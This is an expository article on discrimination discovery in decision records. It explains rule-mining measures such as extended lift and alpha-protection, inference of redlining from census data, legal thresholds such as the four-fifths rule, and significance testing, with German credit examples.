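# Finding discriminatory subgroups with classification rules and nearest-neighbour comparisons

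## Decision records, protected groups and attribute combinations

Discrimination discovery means searching past decisions for groups of people who fared worse than comparable people, apparently because they belong to a protected group such as women or an ethnic minority. The decisions are recorded in a table, where each row lists one person's attributes (age, job, savings, the purpose of a loan) and the decision that a loan officer, an employer, a school or a statistical model made about that person. Economists have studied unequal treatment in lending, hiring and pay since the 1950s, and statistical methods exist for testing an existing suspicion. In 2008 three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, took up the harder problem of finding discrimination without a prior suspicion to test.

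In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) start with a set of decision records, a list of protected groups and a criterion of unequal treatment. The analyst's task is to find every pair of a context and a protected group that meets the criterion. A context is a set of people who share certain attribute values other than the protected ones, such as everyone who asked for credit to buy a used car. The criterion consists of a measure, such as the difference between two refusal rates, and a threshold. A context in which the measure exceeds the threshold is called a discriminatory itemset. It is only evidence for a person to examine, and a court might find nothing unlawful in it.

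The protected group can itself be defined by a combination of attributes. Ruggieri and colleagues allow for this because a bias may affect people who share several characteristics, such as members of an ethnic minority who live in a poor neighbourhood, yet not show up when each characteristic is examined separately.

### Why an overall average misleads

Comparing refusal rates across all applicants can miss discrimination. Suppose a bank receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and refuses 200 of each, or 20%. Among applicants over 52 who want a car loan, however, it refuses 4 of 20 men and 16 of 20 women. The totals match because the bank refuses slightly fewer of the other women (184 of 980) than of the other men (196 of 980). Ruggieri and colleagues also use older women who want car loans as their example of such a niche, and they stress how many niches could go unnoticed in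 a table with dozens of attribute values.

The opposite error is just as easy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*, introduce their visualisation tool DiscriLens with an invented college that accepts 50% of its male applicants and 42% of its female ones. Applicants choose computer science (CS) or electrical engineering (EE) and have a low or a high test score. The published percentages fit these counts:

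| Major and score | Men accepted | Women accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS, low | 2 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 20% for both |
| EE, low | 8 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 40% for both |
| CS, high | 3 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 60% for both |
| EE, high | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 80% for both |
| All applicants | 25 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 50% and 42% |

Within every combination of major and score, men and women have the same chance of admission. The eight-point gap arises because 35 of the 50 women applied to computer science, the more competitive major, compared with only 15 of the 50 men. Scores don't contribute to the gap, since each sex has 30 low scorers and 20 high scorers. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within subgroups.

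The apparent bias depends on how the analyst divides the applicants. When they are divided by score alone, women have lower admission rates than men, at 26.7% against 33.3% among low scorers and 65% against 75% among high scorers. When they are divided by major alone, women have the higher rate in computer science (37.1% against 33.3%) and the lower rate in electrical engineering (53.3% against 57.1%). An analyst who stopped there could report a bias against men in one department and against women in the other, but both differences arise from leaving out the score. Dividing by both score and major clears the college only if the choice of major is a legitimate reason for different decisions (a resolving attribute) and not a stand-in for sex (a proxy attribute), and we cannot tell which from the counts alone.

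### Itemsets, rules and the two standard datasets

Two public datasets recur in this literature. German credit holds 1,000 records of bank account holders, with 20 attributes covering their finances, employment, housing and personal status, and a label of good or bad creditor. The public copy has a coding fault that affects some attributes. Researchers usually treat the bad label as a refused loan. Adult holds 48,842 US census records, each labelled as low or high income. The income label does not record a decision, as a loan refusal does, so Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, use the data to look for income patterns that could contribute to discrimination in later decisions.

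An item is one attribute with one value, such as housing = rent. An itemset is a combination of items, such as {purpose = used car, housing = rent}, and by extension the people who match it. Its support is the share of all records that match. A classification rule has the form

A, B → C

where A is the protected group, B the context and C a decision, usually the negative one. The support of the rule is the share of all records that match A, B and C together. Its confidence is the share with decision C among the records that match A and B:

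conf(A, B → C) = supp(A, B, C) / supp(A, B)

In one rule that Ruggieri and colleagues mined from the German credit data, A is women who are not single, B is people with no known savings and C is the bad label. The rule has a support of 1.3%, or 13 people, and a confidence of 27%, so about 48 women meet its condition. Among everyone with no known savings, including men, the confidence of the bad label is 17.8%. The arrow in a rule expresses a frequency and does not imply a cause.

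Listing all such rules is hard because there are so many. With 20 attributes of four values each, an itemset can omit each attribute or include one of its values, which allows 5²⁰ − 1 nonempty combinations, about 95 trillion. Frequent-itemset miners avoid checking most of them because adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support. If fewer than ten people rent and want a used car, then fewer than ten people rent, want a used car and are over 52. Once the analyst has set a minimum support, the program can discard any itemset that falls below it, along with every longer itemset that contains it.

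Apriori, the algorithm that Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant published in 1994, applies this level by level. The lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery* give a toy database of four shopping baskets: {A, B, D, F}, {A, B, C, D, E}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, D}. The six items can form 63 non-empty itemsets. An itemset counts as frequent here if it occurs in at least two baskets.

1. Apriori counts the six single items and drops F, which occurs once. The 31 larger combinations that contain F go with it, uncounted.
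2. It counts the ten pairs of the remaining items and drops {C, D} and {D, E}.
3. It forms only those triples in which every pair survived. There are five, and all prove frequent.
4. One set of four remains possible, {A, B, C, E}, and it is frequent too.

The program counted 22 combinations instead of 63, and the reduction is far larger on real data. FP-Growth, a later algorithm, finds the same itemsets without generating candidates. It first counts the single items, then stores the records in a tree. Records with the same frequent items share a branch, and each node stores a count. For each item, the algorithm collects the branches that lead to it, builds a smaller tree from them and repeats the procedure.

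The minimum support also removes small niches of real discrimination. Pedreschi and colleagues note that a minimum of 2% means 20 people in German credit but 976 in Adult, where a niche is likely to involve far fewer people. Lowering the minimum restores the small contexts but also adds a great many others. At 1%, German credit already yields millions of rules.

### Measuring unequal treatment in a context

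For each context the analyst can set out the decisions in a two-by-two table. Take a context with 100 applicants:

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Unprotected | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The refusal rate is p₁ = 0.50 in the protected group, p₂ = 0.10 in the unprotected group and p = 0.18 in the context as a whole. All the common measures combine these three numbers:

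| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | 0.40 |
| Selection lift, or risk ratio | p₁ / p₂ | 5 |
| Extended lift | p₁ / p | 2.78 |
| Odds ratio | p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) | 9 |
| Relative chance | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) | 0.56 |

The word "risk" comes from epidemiology, where the outcome is often a disease. Rule miners use other names for the same quantities, such as "selection lift" and "odds lift" in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013). Wang and colleagues subtract acceptance rates, so a disadvantage is negative in their formula. Reversing the sign gives the risk difference in the table.

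Extended lift, the measure used in the early rule-mining papers, can also be read as a measure of over-representation in the legal sense. Protected applicants make up 55.6% of the refusals (10 of 18) but only 20% of the applicants, and 55.6 divided by 20 is again 2.78. A weakness of extended lift is that it depends on the protected group's share of applicants, even when the bank treats each group exactly as before. If the refusal rates stay at 50% and 10% but the protected group now has 80 of the 100 applicants, the overall refusal rate rises to 42% and the extended lift falls to 1.19, because the protected group's rate is being compared with an average made up mostly of its own members.

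Pedreschi and colleagues observe that whenever the risk difference is above zero, the three lifts and ratios of refusal are above 1 and the relative chance is below 1. All these measures therefore point in the same direction, but they can rank contexts differently. For example, refusal rates of 10% and 1% give a risk ratio of 10 and a risk difference of 0.09, while rates of 90% and 50% give a risk ratio of only 1.8 but a risk difference of 0.40. Ratios of refusals favour contexts where refusal is rare, and differences favour those where a larger share of the group bears the extra burden. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the odds ratio stays close to the risk ratio as long as refusals are rare, because the odds p/(1 − p) are then almost equal to p. At refusal rates of 1% and 0.2%, the risk ratio is 5 and the odds ratio is 5.04. At the rates in the table, the odds ratio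 is nearly twice the risk ratio.

These differences matter because analysts have time to read only the top-ranked rules. An analyst who picks a measure for convenience therefore also affects which complaints come to light. Pedreschi and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranking rules from German credit under each measure, with a minimum support of 2%. The lowest risk ratio on the risk-ratio list was 2.10, yet the list by risk difference omitted a rule with a risk ratio of 6.26. The list by odds ratio matched the risk-ratio list much better, omitting no rule with a risk ratio above 2.48. The list by extended lift was the worst match and omitted the rule with the highest risk ratio, 9.5.

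### Direct and indirect discrimination, and legal thresholds

Ruggieri and colleagues take the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination from legal writing. Discrimination is direct when rules or procedures explicitly put a disproportionate burden on a disadvantaged group. It is indirect when they impose the same burden, intentionally or not, without mentioning the protected attribute. The usual example of indirect discrimination is redlining, in which a lender turns down people from a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

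Data mining uses the terms "direct" and "indirect" discrimination differently from the law. Ruggieri and colleagues call discrimination direct when the records contain the protected attribute, so that a rule's condition can include it, and indirect when the analyst has to supply it from another source, such as census data. A "direct" rule in this sense shows only that protected people fared worse in a given context. The reason may be a neutral-looking requirement, which a lawyer would class as indirect discrimination.

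Legal systems also differ in how they measure discrimination. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, UK legislation mentions the risk difference, the EU Court of Justice has emphasised the risk ratio, and US courts mainly compare selection rates, which corresponds to the relative chance. Of the measures they compared with the risk ratio on the German credit data, the relative chance shared the fewest top rules with it. A European and an American analyst could therefore start with the same records and investigate largely different contexts.

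The best-known numerical threshold is the American four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the context of 100 applicants above, the relative chance of 0.56 is well below the threshold. The invented college, with all majors combined, passes at 0.84. The context with refusal rates of 10% and 1% also passes, at 0.91, although its protected applicants are ten times as likely to be refused.

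The rule's standing is now in doubt. Disparate-impact liability in US employment law dates back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. On 9 June 2026, the US Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, though it also describes them as "still in effect today". The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reported that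 the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but news coverage through early December did not report a final rule.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law. For users of discrimination discovery, the opinion's demand for specific causation may matter more than what happens to the 80% figure. Under the opinion, a plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice caused the disparity, which the Supreme Court had already required in 1989. A mined context shows which applicants fared worse, but an investigator still has to find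 the practice responsible.

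## Mining classification rules for unequal treatment, 2008–2010

The Pisa group's method for finding such contexts began with a concern that models trained on prejudiced decisions could repeat them. Lenders and insurers were using models built from past records to assess applicants. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, defined what makes a mined rule discriminatory. They also showed that deleting the protected attributes from the data does not guarantee fair rules, because someone can combine the remaining attributes with outside knowledge. In 2010 Ruggieri and colleagues extended the work and presented it as a way to search past decisions, whether made by people or programs.

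### Which combinations count as protected

Before looking at any decisions, the analyst lists potentially discriminatory (PD) itemsets, which describe the people whom a decision-maker might treat unfairly. A PD itemset only identifies a protected group, unlike a discriminatory itemset.

The list includes combinations of attribute values as well as single values, because people can be prejudiced against a combination without being prejudiced against its parts. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of the superstition about black cats crossing one's path, which is held by people who have nothing against cats in general or the colour black. Their human examples include pregnant women and older people in weak economic conditions. US courts use the term "gender-plus allegations" for related complaints, in which the employer is said to discriminate on sex plus something else. The Pisa researchers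 mention the term in their chapter of Custers, Calders and colleagues' *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013).

Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, distinguish two ways grounds of discrimination can combine. In compound discrimination, each ground adds its own disadvantage, as when migrant women have trouble finding suitable work because they are migrants and earn less because they are women. Intersectional discrimination is specific to the combination, as with a stereotype about African American women that people don't apply to women in general or to African Americans in general.

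Ruggieri and colleagues impose one requirement on the list: if two itemsets are on it, their combination must be on it too. They reason that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups form a smaller group that is, if anything, worse off. The requirement also ensures that the program can split any rule's condition into a protected part A and a context B in exactly one way, by taking as A the largest part of the condition that is on the list. There cannot be two different largest parts, because their combination would also be on the list and would be larger than either.

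For German credit, the list starts from four items: women who are not single, people over 52, foreign workers, and a job category for the unemployed and unskilled non-residents. These give 15 protected combinations. A condition such as {non-single woman, over 52, purpose = used car} splits into A = {non-single woman, over 52} and B = {purpose = used car}.

The choice of items for the list affects every later comparison. Because the job category is on the list, the program always puts it in A, not B. A rule about unemployed women therefore compares them with everyone in the context, including men with steady skilled jobs, and a high ratio may be due more to unemployment than to sex. An analyst who regards employment as a legitimate reason for refusing credit (a resolving attribute) should leave the job category off the list so that it can help define the context.

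### Alpha-protection

Removing the protected part A from a rule A, B → C leaves the base rule B → C, which covers everyone in the context B. The extended lift, or elift, is the confidence of the full rule divided by the confidence of the base rule.

The analyst chooses a threshold α for how much disproportion to tolerate. A rule is α-protective if its extended lift is below α, and α-discriminatory if the lift is α or higher. Ruggieri and colleagues use 3 in their examples but do not recommend a value. In the 2013 chapter, they suggest that legislation could supply one.

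At α = 3, the rule about non-single women with no known savings is protective, since their rate of bad labels is only 1.52 times the rate for everyone with no known savings. A rule on the other side of the threshold is

age over 52, non-single woman, purpose = used car → bad

The rule has a support of 0.3%, a confidence of 100% and an extended lift of 6.06. The extended lift is the rule's confidence divided by 16.5%, the share of all people seeking credit for a used car who received the bad label.

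In a dataset of 1,000 records, a support of 0.3% means three women, and the confidence of 100% means that no other woman in the data met the condition. If one of the three had received the good label, the confidence would have been 67% and the lift a little over 4. The rule also does not show whether age, sex or their combination matters, because the base rule drops both items at once. To find out, the analyst would have to look up the separate rules for older people and for non-single women among those who wanted a used car. Even then, as the authors warn in the volume by Custers and colleagues, a high lift does not establish that being a woman was the reason for the decision.

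A proof in the appendix by Ruggieri and colleagues implies that extended lift also has a ceiling, which is the number of people in the context divided by the number of protected people in it. One German credit rule reaches this ceiling. Its context is the 18 people who had been in their jobs for one to four years and had large savings. Only two of them were over 52, and only those two received the bad label. The rate of bad labels was therefore 100% among the over-52s and 11.1% in the whole context, which gives a lift of 9, equal to 18 divided by 2. A protected group that makes up half of its context can never have a lift above 2, even if a lender refuses every member of the group and accepts everyone else. A ranking by extended lift therefore favours protected groups that are very small relative to their contexts.

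### The stronger form for two-valued decisions

When only two decisions are possible, a modest shortfall in one of them can correspond to a large excess in the other. Ruggieri and colleagues show this with non-single women who wanted a used car and had no checking account. There were 13 of them, and the outcomes were as follows:

| Decision | Non-single women in the context | Everyone in the context | Extended lift |
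|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 84.6% (11 women) | 96.3% | 0.88 |
| Bad credit | 15.4% (2 women) | 3.7% | 4.15 |

A program that examines only the rule for good credit finds a lift of 0.88 and reports nothing. If the minimum support is 1%, the miner has already discarded the rule for bad credit, which has a support of only 0.2%. But the rule for good credit is enough, because each percentage for bad credit is 100% minus the percentage for good credit.

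The stronger test calculates both lifts from whichever rule is available. Write p₁ for the confidence of the rule and p for the confidence of its base rule. The measure, which the authors call glift, is

- p₁ / p, if p₁ is at least p
- (1 − p₁) / (1 − p), otherwise

The glift is always the larger of the two lifts, so it is never below 1. A rule is strongly α-protective if its glift is below α, which means both lifts are below α. Otherwise it is strongly α-discriminatory. The used-car example fails this stronger test at α = 3 and α = 4, although its good-credit rule passes the ordinary test.

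The stronger form brings back rules that the minimum support was supposed to exclude, and the 4.15 in the example depends on two women. It also ignores the direction of the difference. In another German credit rule, non-single women with less than a year in their jobs, no known property and no supporting party all received the good label, at 2.14 times the rate for everyone in those circumstances. This rule counts as strongly 2-discriminatory even though the women did better than the others. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that such a rule may reflect affirmative action. An analyst using the stronger form therefore has to check which decision was more frequent than expected before calling a result a disadvantage.

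### How the program checks the rules

The program treats the decision as one more item in each record and proceeds in four steps.

1. A standard miner, such as Apriori or FP-Growth, finds all the frequent itemsets and their supports.
2. The program turns each frequent itemset that includes a decision into one rule, with the decision on the right of the arrow and everything else on the left. It computes the rule's confidence from the supports that the miner has already counted.
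3. It splits each condition into A and B. Rules with a protected part go into one collection (PD rules) and rules without one go into another (potentially non-discriminatory, or PND, rules). The program groups the rules by the length of B to make later searches faster.
4. For each PD rule A, B → C, it looks up the base rule B → C among the PND rules, divides the two confidences and compares the result with α.

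The base rule is always available because dropping A from an itemset can't lower its support, so the miner will have kept the shorter itemset. The method can therefore use an ordinary itemset miner without returning to the original records for every comparison. An earlier system, Rauch and Simunek's 4ft-Miner, could also search for conditions that raised a rate above the average in a context, but its users had to specify A and B as sets of attributes, so it could not work directly from a list of protected combinations.

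Ruggieri and colleagues ran their program on the German credit dataset with three levels of minimum support. They timed it on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory, excluding the initial search for frequent itemsets.

| Minimum support | Frequent itemsets | PD rules | PND rules | Time to extract rules | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 people) | 6.6 million | 1.45 million | 1.27 million | 38 s | 13.5 s |
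| 0.5% (5 people) | 26.8 million | 6.4 million | 5.3 million | 163 s | 55 s |
| 0.3% (3 people) | 79.0 million | 20.0 million | 15.9 million | 519 s | 165 s |

The computation was manageable even in 2010, but the output was far too large to read. At a minimum support of 0.3%, there are 20,000 PD rules for every person in the dataset. This count includes every rule that mentions a protected group, for good credit as well as bad, before the program applies the threshold α. Many of the rules describe the same people. For example, three applicants who share 12 attribute values match every combination of those values, which makes 4,095 itemsets.

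A minimum support is defended on legal as well as computational grounds, since it sets the smallest number of possible victims that a rule must have. In the German credit data, lowering it increased both the number of discriminatory rules and the highest lift. For example, a rule about non-single women with skilled jobs, real estate and one to four years in their employment has a support of 1.1%, a confidence of 48% and a lift of 2.39. A rule about people over 52 with the same length of employment and two existing credits has a support of 0.5% and a lift of 3.60. The rule with a lift of 9 has a support of 0.2%. Some of this rise may reflect unfairness in small groups, but part of it follows from the ceiling on the lift, and part may be chance. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) had by then added tests of statistical significance.

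An analyst can also reduce the number of rules by requiring a minimum confidence for the base rule, but this removes contexts where the negative decision is rare. For example, if the base rule must have a confidence of at least 20%, no extended lift can be above 5. This threshold would remove the used-car rule, whose base confidence is 16.5%, along with weaker findings.

To see whether the results depended on the list of protected items, Ruggieri and colleagues replaced it with single men and people aged 41 to 52. Rules for bad credit became much less frequent and had lower lifts, while rules for good credit became slightly more frequent and had slightly higher lifts. This is consistent with the original list describing people who fared worse and the second list describing people who fared better. The check is rough, however, because single men are the largest personal-status category in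 the data, and the maximum possible lift for a large group is low whatever the bank does.

### Inferring discrimination when the protected attribute is missing

Many datasets do not record race or ethnicity, and in some settings collecting this information is unlawful or impractical. Mining then finds only potentially non-discriminatory (PND) rules. One of these might show that applicants from a certain neighbourhood rarely get credit, which could be redlining or have some other explanation. Ruggieri and colleagues use census figures to connect the neighbourhood with a protected group.

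In their invented example, a New York bank gives the bad label to 25% of applicants in the city and to 95% of applicants from neighbourhood 10451. According to the census, 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Suppose that 100 residents apply and 80 of them are black. The bank gives the bad label to 95 people, so only five get the good one. Even if all five are black, the other 75 black applicants get the bad label. That is 93.75% of black applicants, which is 3.75 times the rate for the city.

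The first inference theorem generalises this argument. Let D be an unprotected itemset, such as the neighbourhood, B the context, A the protected group and C the decision. The analyst knows two rates from the decision records:

γ = conf(D, B → C) and p = conf(B → C)

Outside knowledge provides two minimum values:

conf(A, B → D) ≥ β₁ and conf(D, B → A) ≥ β₂

In words, at least a share β₁ of the protected people in the context match D, and at least a share β₂ of the people who match D are protected. The theorem then gives a lower limit for the rate of decision C in the protected group:

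conf(A, B → C) ≥ (β₁ / β₂)(β₂ + γ − 1)

Dividing this limit by p gives a lower limit for the extended lift. If the result is at least α, the rule A, B → C is α-discriminatory, even though the decision records do not include the protected attribute.

The proof by Ruggieri and colleagues uses the overlap between two groups of people who match D: those who are protected, a share β₂, and those who received decision C, a share γ. If these shares add up to more than 1, some people must belong to both groups, and they make up at least β₂ + γ − 1 of the people who match D. Multiplying by β₁ / β₂ converts this into a share of the protected people in the context. If β₂ + γ is 1 or less, the two groups need not overlap and the lower limit is useless. The same argument, applied to people who did not receive C, gives an upper limit, which allows the stronger test for two-valued decisions.

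In the redlining example, the authors define A as black residents of neighbourhood 10451. Everyone in A therefore matches D, and β₁ is 1. With β₂ = 0.80, γ = 0.95 and p = 0.25:

conf(A, B → C) ≥ (1 / 0.80)(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.9375

elift(A, B → C) ≥ 0.9375 / 0.25 = 3.75

Here the list of protected itemsets contains combinations of an ethnic group and a neighbourhood, but not the neighbourhood alone. A list of single attribute values could not represent this, so the redlining analysis depends on listing combinations.

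The conclusion concerns only the black residents of one neighbourhood, compared with all applicants in the city. To draw a conclusion about black New Yorkers as a whole, an analyst would need to know what share of them live in the neighbourhood. If that share were 2%, for example, β₁ would be 0.02 and the theorem would guarantee a rate of only 1.9%, far below the city's 25%.

The same calculation applies to the neighbours who are not black. They make up 20 of the 100 applicants, and at least 15 of them must have received the bad label. Their rate is therefore at least 75%, and their lift at least 3. The theorem shows that black residents received the bad label at a high rate, but not that the bank treated them worse than their other neighbours. The charge of redlining also depends on judging that the neighbourhood is a proxy for race and not a legitimate reason for refusing credit.

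### How much outside knowledge the inference needs

A second example from Ruggieri and colleagues tests the theorem on real records, in a context where the protected people do not all match D. It looks at German credit applicants with a critical credit history, little in savings, no checking account and nearly three years or more at the same address. Of these applicants, 2.7% have the bad label, compared with 16.7% of those aged 30 or under. Ruggieri and colleagues treat the data as if they did not record sex, and suppose the analyst knows that 95% of these younger applicants are non-single women.

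To conclude anything about non-single women in general, the analyst must also know what share of the non-single women in the context are young. If 99% of them were older than 30, the decisions about young people would hardly affect them. If 70% are young, the theorem guarantees a lift of at least 3.19. The German credit dataset records sex and marital status, so this bound could be compared with the actual lift of 3.37.

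Less precise outside knowledge weakens the result, and errors in β₂ do more damage than errors in β₁:

| Share of non-single women who are young (β₁) | Share of young people who are non-single women (β₂) | Guaranteed lift |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 3.19 |
| 66.5% | 95% | 3.03 |
| 70% | 90% | 1.93 |

The reason is clearer if the formula for the lower limit is rewritten as β₁(1 − (1 − γ)/β₂). Reducing β₁ by 5% reduces the limit by 5%. Reducing β₂ increases the amount subtracted from 1, and when γ is low, little remains after the subtraction.

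Both shares must also describe the applicants in the records who fall within the context, whereas a census describes residents. If black residents of a neighbourhood apply for loans less often than their neighbours, perhaps because they expect a refusal, their share of applicants will be lower than their share of the population, and using the census figure will make the guaranteed lift too high.

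To measure how much they could find with the theorem, Ruggieri and colleagues removed the protected items from the rules but took the outside knowledge from the full German credit data. This gave them exact values for every sufficiently frequent association between protected and unprotected itemsets. At a minimum support of 0.3%, they could infer 390 strongly 4-discriminatory PD rules.

The 390 rules show what the theorem can do with nearly perfect information. The simulated background knowledge consisted of 2.1 million association rules at a minimum support of 1%, and 24.2 million at 0.3%. The paper estimates that statistics, surveys and experts would supply a few thousand in practice. With at most three items in the condition of each background rule, which is closer to what a published table offers, the best result was two rules that were strongly 2.45-discriminatory. A regulator with only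 ordinary census tables could therefore confirm a suspicion about a particular neighbourhood, but could not expect to discover many hidden niches of discrimination.

The search is slower than in the direct case because the program has to check every way of dividing a condition into D and B. A condition with ten items has 1,024 possible divisions. To save time, the program examines the background rules in descending order of confidence and stops once β₂ is too low for the theorem to give a useful result. At a minimum support of 1% and α = 2, this and a related check reduced the running time from 434 to 136 seconds.

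### Inferring the rate for women from the rate for men

The 2010 article adds a second theorem for attributes with two values. With the first theorem, an analyst can't infer anything about women from a rule about men, because no man is a woman and β₂ is therefore zero. But the overall rate in a context is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so the analyst can calculate the women's rate from the overall rate, the men's rate and the share of women.

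The example concerns foreign workers in the context of single men who rent their homes, have been in their jobs for one to four years and want to buy a new car. Everyone in this context who is not a foreign worker has the good label, compared with 90% of the whole context. If foreign workers make up exactly half of the context, 80% of them must have the good label, since the average of 100% and 80% is 90%. Their rate of bad labels is then 20%, twice the overall rate of 10%, which agrees with the actual records.

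If the analyst knows only that the share of foreign workers is between 49.5% and 50.5%, the theorem guarantees a lift of just 1.62, which is lower than necessary. Solving the weighted average at the two ends of the range gives lifts of 2.02 and 1.98, so the true lift must lie between them. The theorem's formula gives a lower figure because it uses the smallest possible share in one term and the largest in another, although the actual share can't be both.

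### Loan repayments instead of loan decisions

Ruggieri and colleagues also applied the method to 827 loans from a Czech bank, which the organisers of a data-mining conference had released for a competition in 1999. The outcome in this dataset is whether the client repaid the loan without problems. Because this records the client's behaviour, a difference in rates between groups is not evidence that the bank discriminated. They were interested in how a bank might then use such records. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker judges individuals by the average performance of their group, and a bank that mined its repayment records could start doing this without noticing.

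One rule covers clients over 56 who lived in high-crime districts, had no credit card and took out loans of 30 to 42 months. Half of them had trouble repaying, which is 6.17 times the rate for clients of all ages in the same circumstances. The rule's support is 0.3%, or about three people, so a bank that turned it into a lending policy would be refusing older applicants because of those few cases.

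Another example shows how the policy could arise even if the bank had deleted age from its data. Among clients with loans of similar length in districts with the highest crime and unemployment, 6% had trouble repaying. In those districts that contained only one or two cities, the figure was 25%. All the clients in this smaller group were over 56, and they made up 80% of the older clients in the wider group. A policy against borrowers from such districts would therefore affect only older people. The article describes the rule for older clients as strongly 4.2-discriminatory, but 4.2 is the ratio for the smaller group (25% divided by 6%). The theorem guarantees only that at least 20% of all the older clients (80% of 25%) had trouble repaying, which gives a lift of about 3.3. This lower figure still supports the point that deleting age does not rule out such a policy.

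### Objections from 2011 and the DCUBE database

By 2011 members of the Pisa group were themselves pointing to weaknesses in rule mining. In *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) proposed comparing each person with their nearest neighbours to overcome the legal and technical limits of existing methods. The lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery* explain those limits.

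The legal objection is that people in the same context may still differ in ways that justify different decisions. If the context is everyone who applied for jobs in New York, the women and men in it may have different skills, and an employer can argue this in court. An analyst can respond by adding qualifications to the context, but each added item leaves fewer people to compare. The used-car rule covers only three women even with a single item in its context, and it includes no information about their income or debts.

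The group had tried to deal with this objection within the rule framework. *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) presented LP2DD, which mines rules and then uses a logic program to apply legal concepts to them. One concept is the genuine occupational requirement, a job requirement that the law accepts as a reason for rejecting applicants. In an invented example from the slides, an employer rejects 58% of the women who apply in New York. It also rejects 81% of all applicants who can't drive a truck, and 91% of the women can't drive one.

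The system treats a rule about a protected group as an instance of a rule about a legitimate requirement if it passes two tests. Both use a chosen number p between 0 and 1, which here is a level of agreement and no longer a refusal rate. First, the rejection rate among people who fail the requirement must be at least p times the rate in the protected group. Second, the share of the protected group that fails the requirement must be at least p. The example passes both tests for any p up to 0.91, which is so close to 1 that, according to the slides, there is no discrimination.

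That conclusion is too generous to the employer. Suppose that 100 women apply, nine of whom can drive a truck, and that the employer rejects all nine along with 49 of the others. The women's rejection rate is still 58%, and both tests give the same result, although the employer has rejected every qualified woman. The tests show that a requirement could account for much of the disparity. To learn whether it does, the analyst has to compare women and men who meet it.

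The technical objection is that itemset mining works with categories, so the analyst must first divide age, income or loan amount into ranges, along with numeric decisions such as wages or interest rates. In the German credit data, the boundary for older applicants is 52.6 years, so an applicant of 53 belongs to a protected group and one of 52 does not. The program treats a person of 53 as no more similar to one of 52 than to one of 25. Moving the boundary by a year could change which people a three-person rule covers, and therefore its lift. Ruggieri and colleagues had already named continuous attributes and decisions as open problems in 2010.

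The remaining objection in the slides is that the results are hard to interpret. The method produces many local rules, each about one niche, but no overall description of who suffers discrimination. Two rules may cover the same three people or entirely different ones, and the analyst cannot tell which from the rules' lifts or supports.

The group responded with *DCUBE* (Pedreschi, Turini and Ruggieri, 2010), a tool demonstrated at the SIGMOD database conference. It stores the extracted rules in an Oracle database, adds functions and procedures for analysing discrimination, and lets the analyst search the rules with SQL, the standard query language for databases. An analyst could, for instance, request all contexts in which older women have an extended lift above 3 and a support of at least 2%, then change the measure or the group without mining the data again. This makes a collection of 20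 million rules searchable, but the analyst still has to decide which groups and contexts to ask about, and a query may return thousands of overlapping rules.

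## Separating discoveries from chance and from faulty data

A high lift can arise by chance, especially in a context of only a few people, and the lift alone doesn't show how likely that is. In 2009, Pedreschi and colleagues therefore computed each measure from a rule's two-by-two table and assessed its significance with standard statistical methods for proportions. These methods treat the recorded decisions as a sample of how the bank decides, since another year's applicants would have produced somewhat different rates.

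### What a confidence interval adds to a lift

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. For a risk difference between n₁ protected and n₂ unprotected people, the usual formula is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

In the earlier context of 100 applicants, a bank refuses 10 of 20 protected people and 8 of 80 others. The risk difference is 0.40, and the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.63. With ten times as many people and the same refusal rates, the interval narrows to between 0.33 and 0.47. The extended lift is 2.78 in both cases, so ranking by lift places the two contexts equally.

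Using the interval instead of the estimate can also change which contexts an analyst reports. The risk ratio in the smaller context is 5, with an interval from about 2.3 to 11. An analyst who tolerates ratios up to 3 would report this context based on the estimate, but not if the whole interval must lie above 3.

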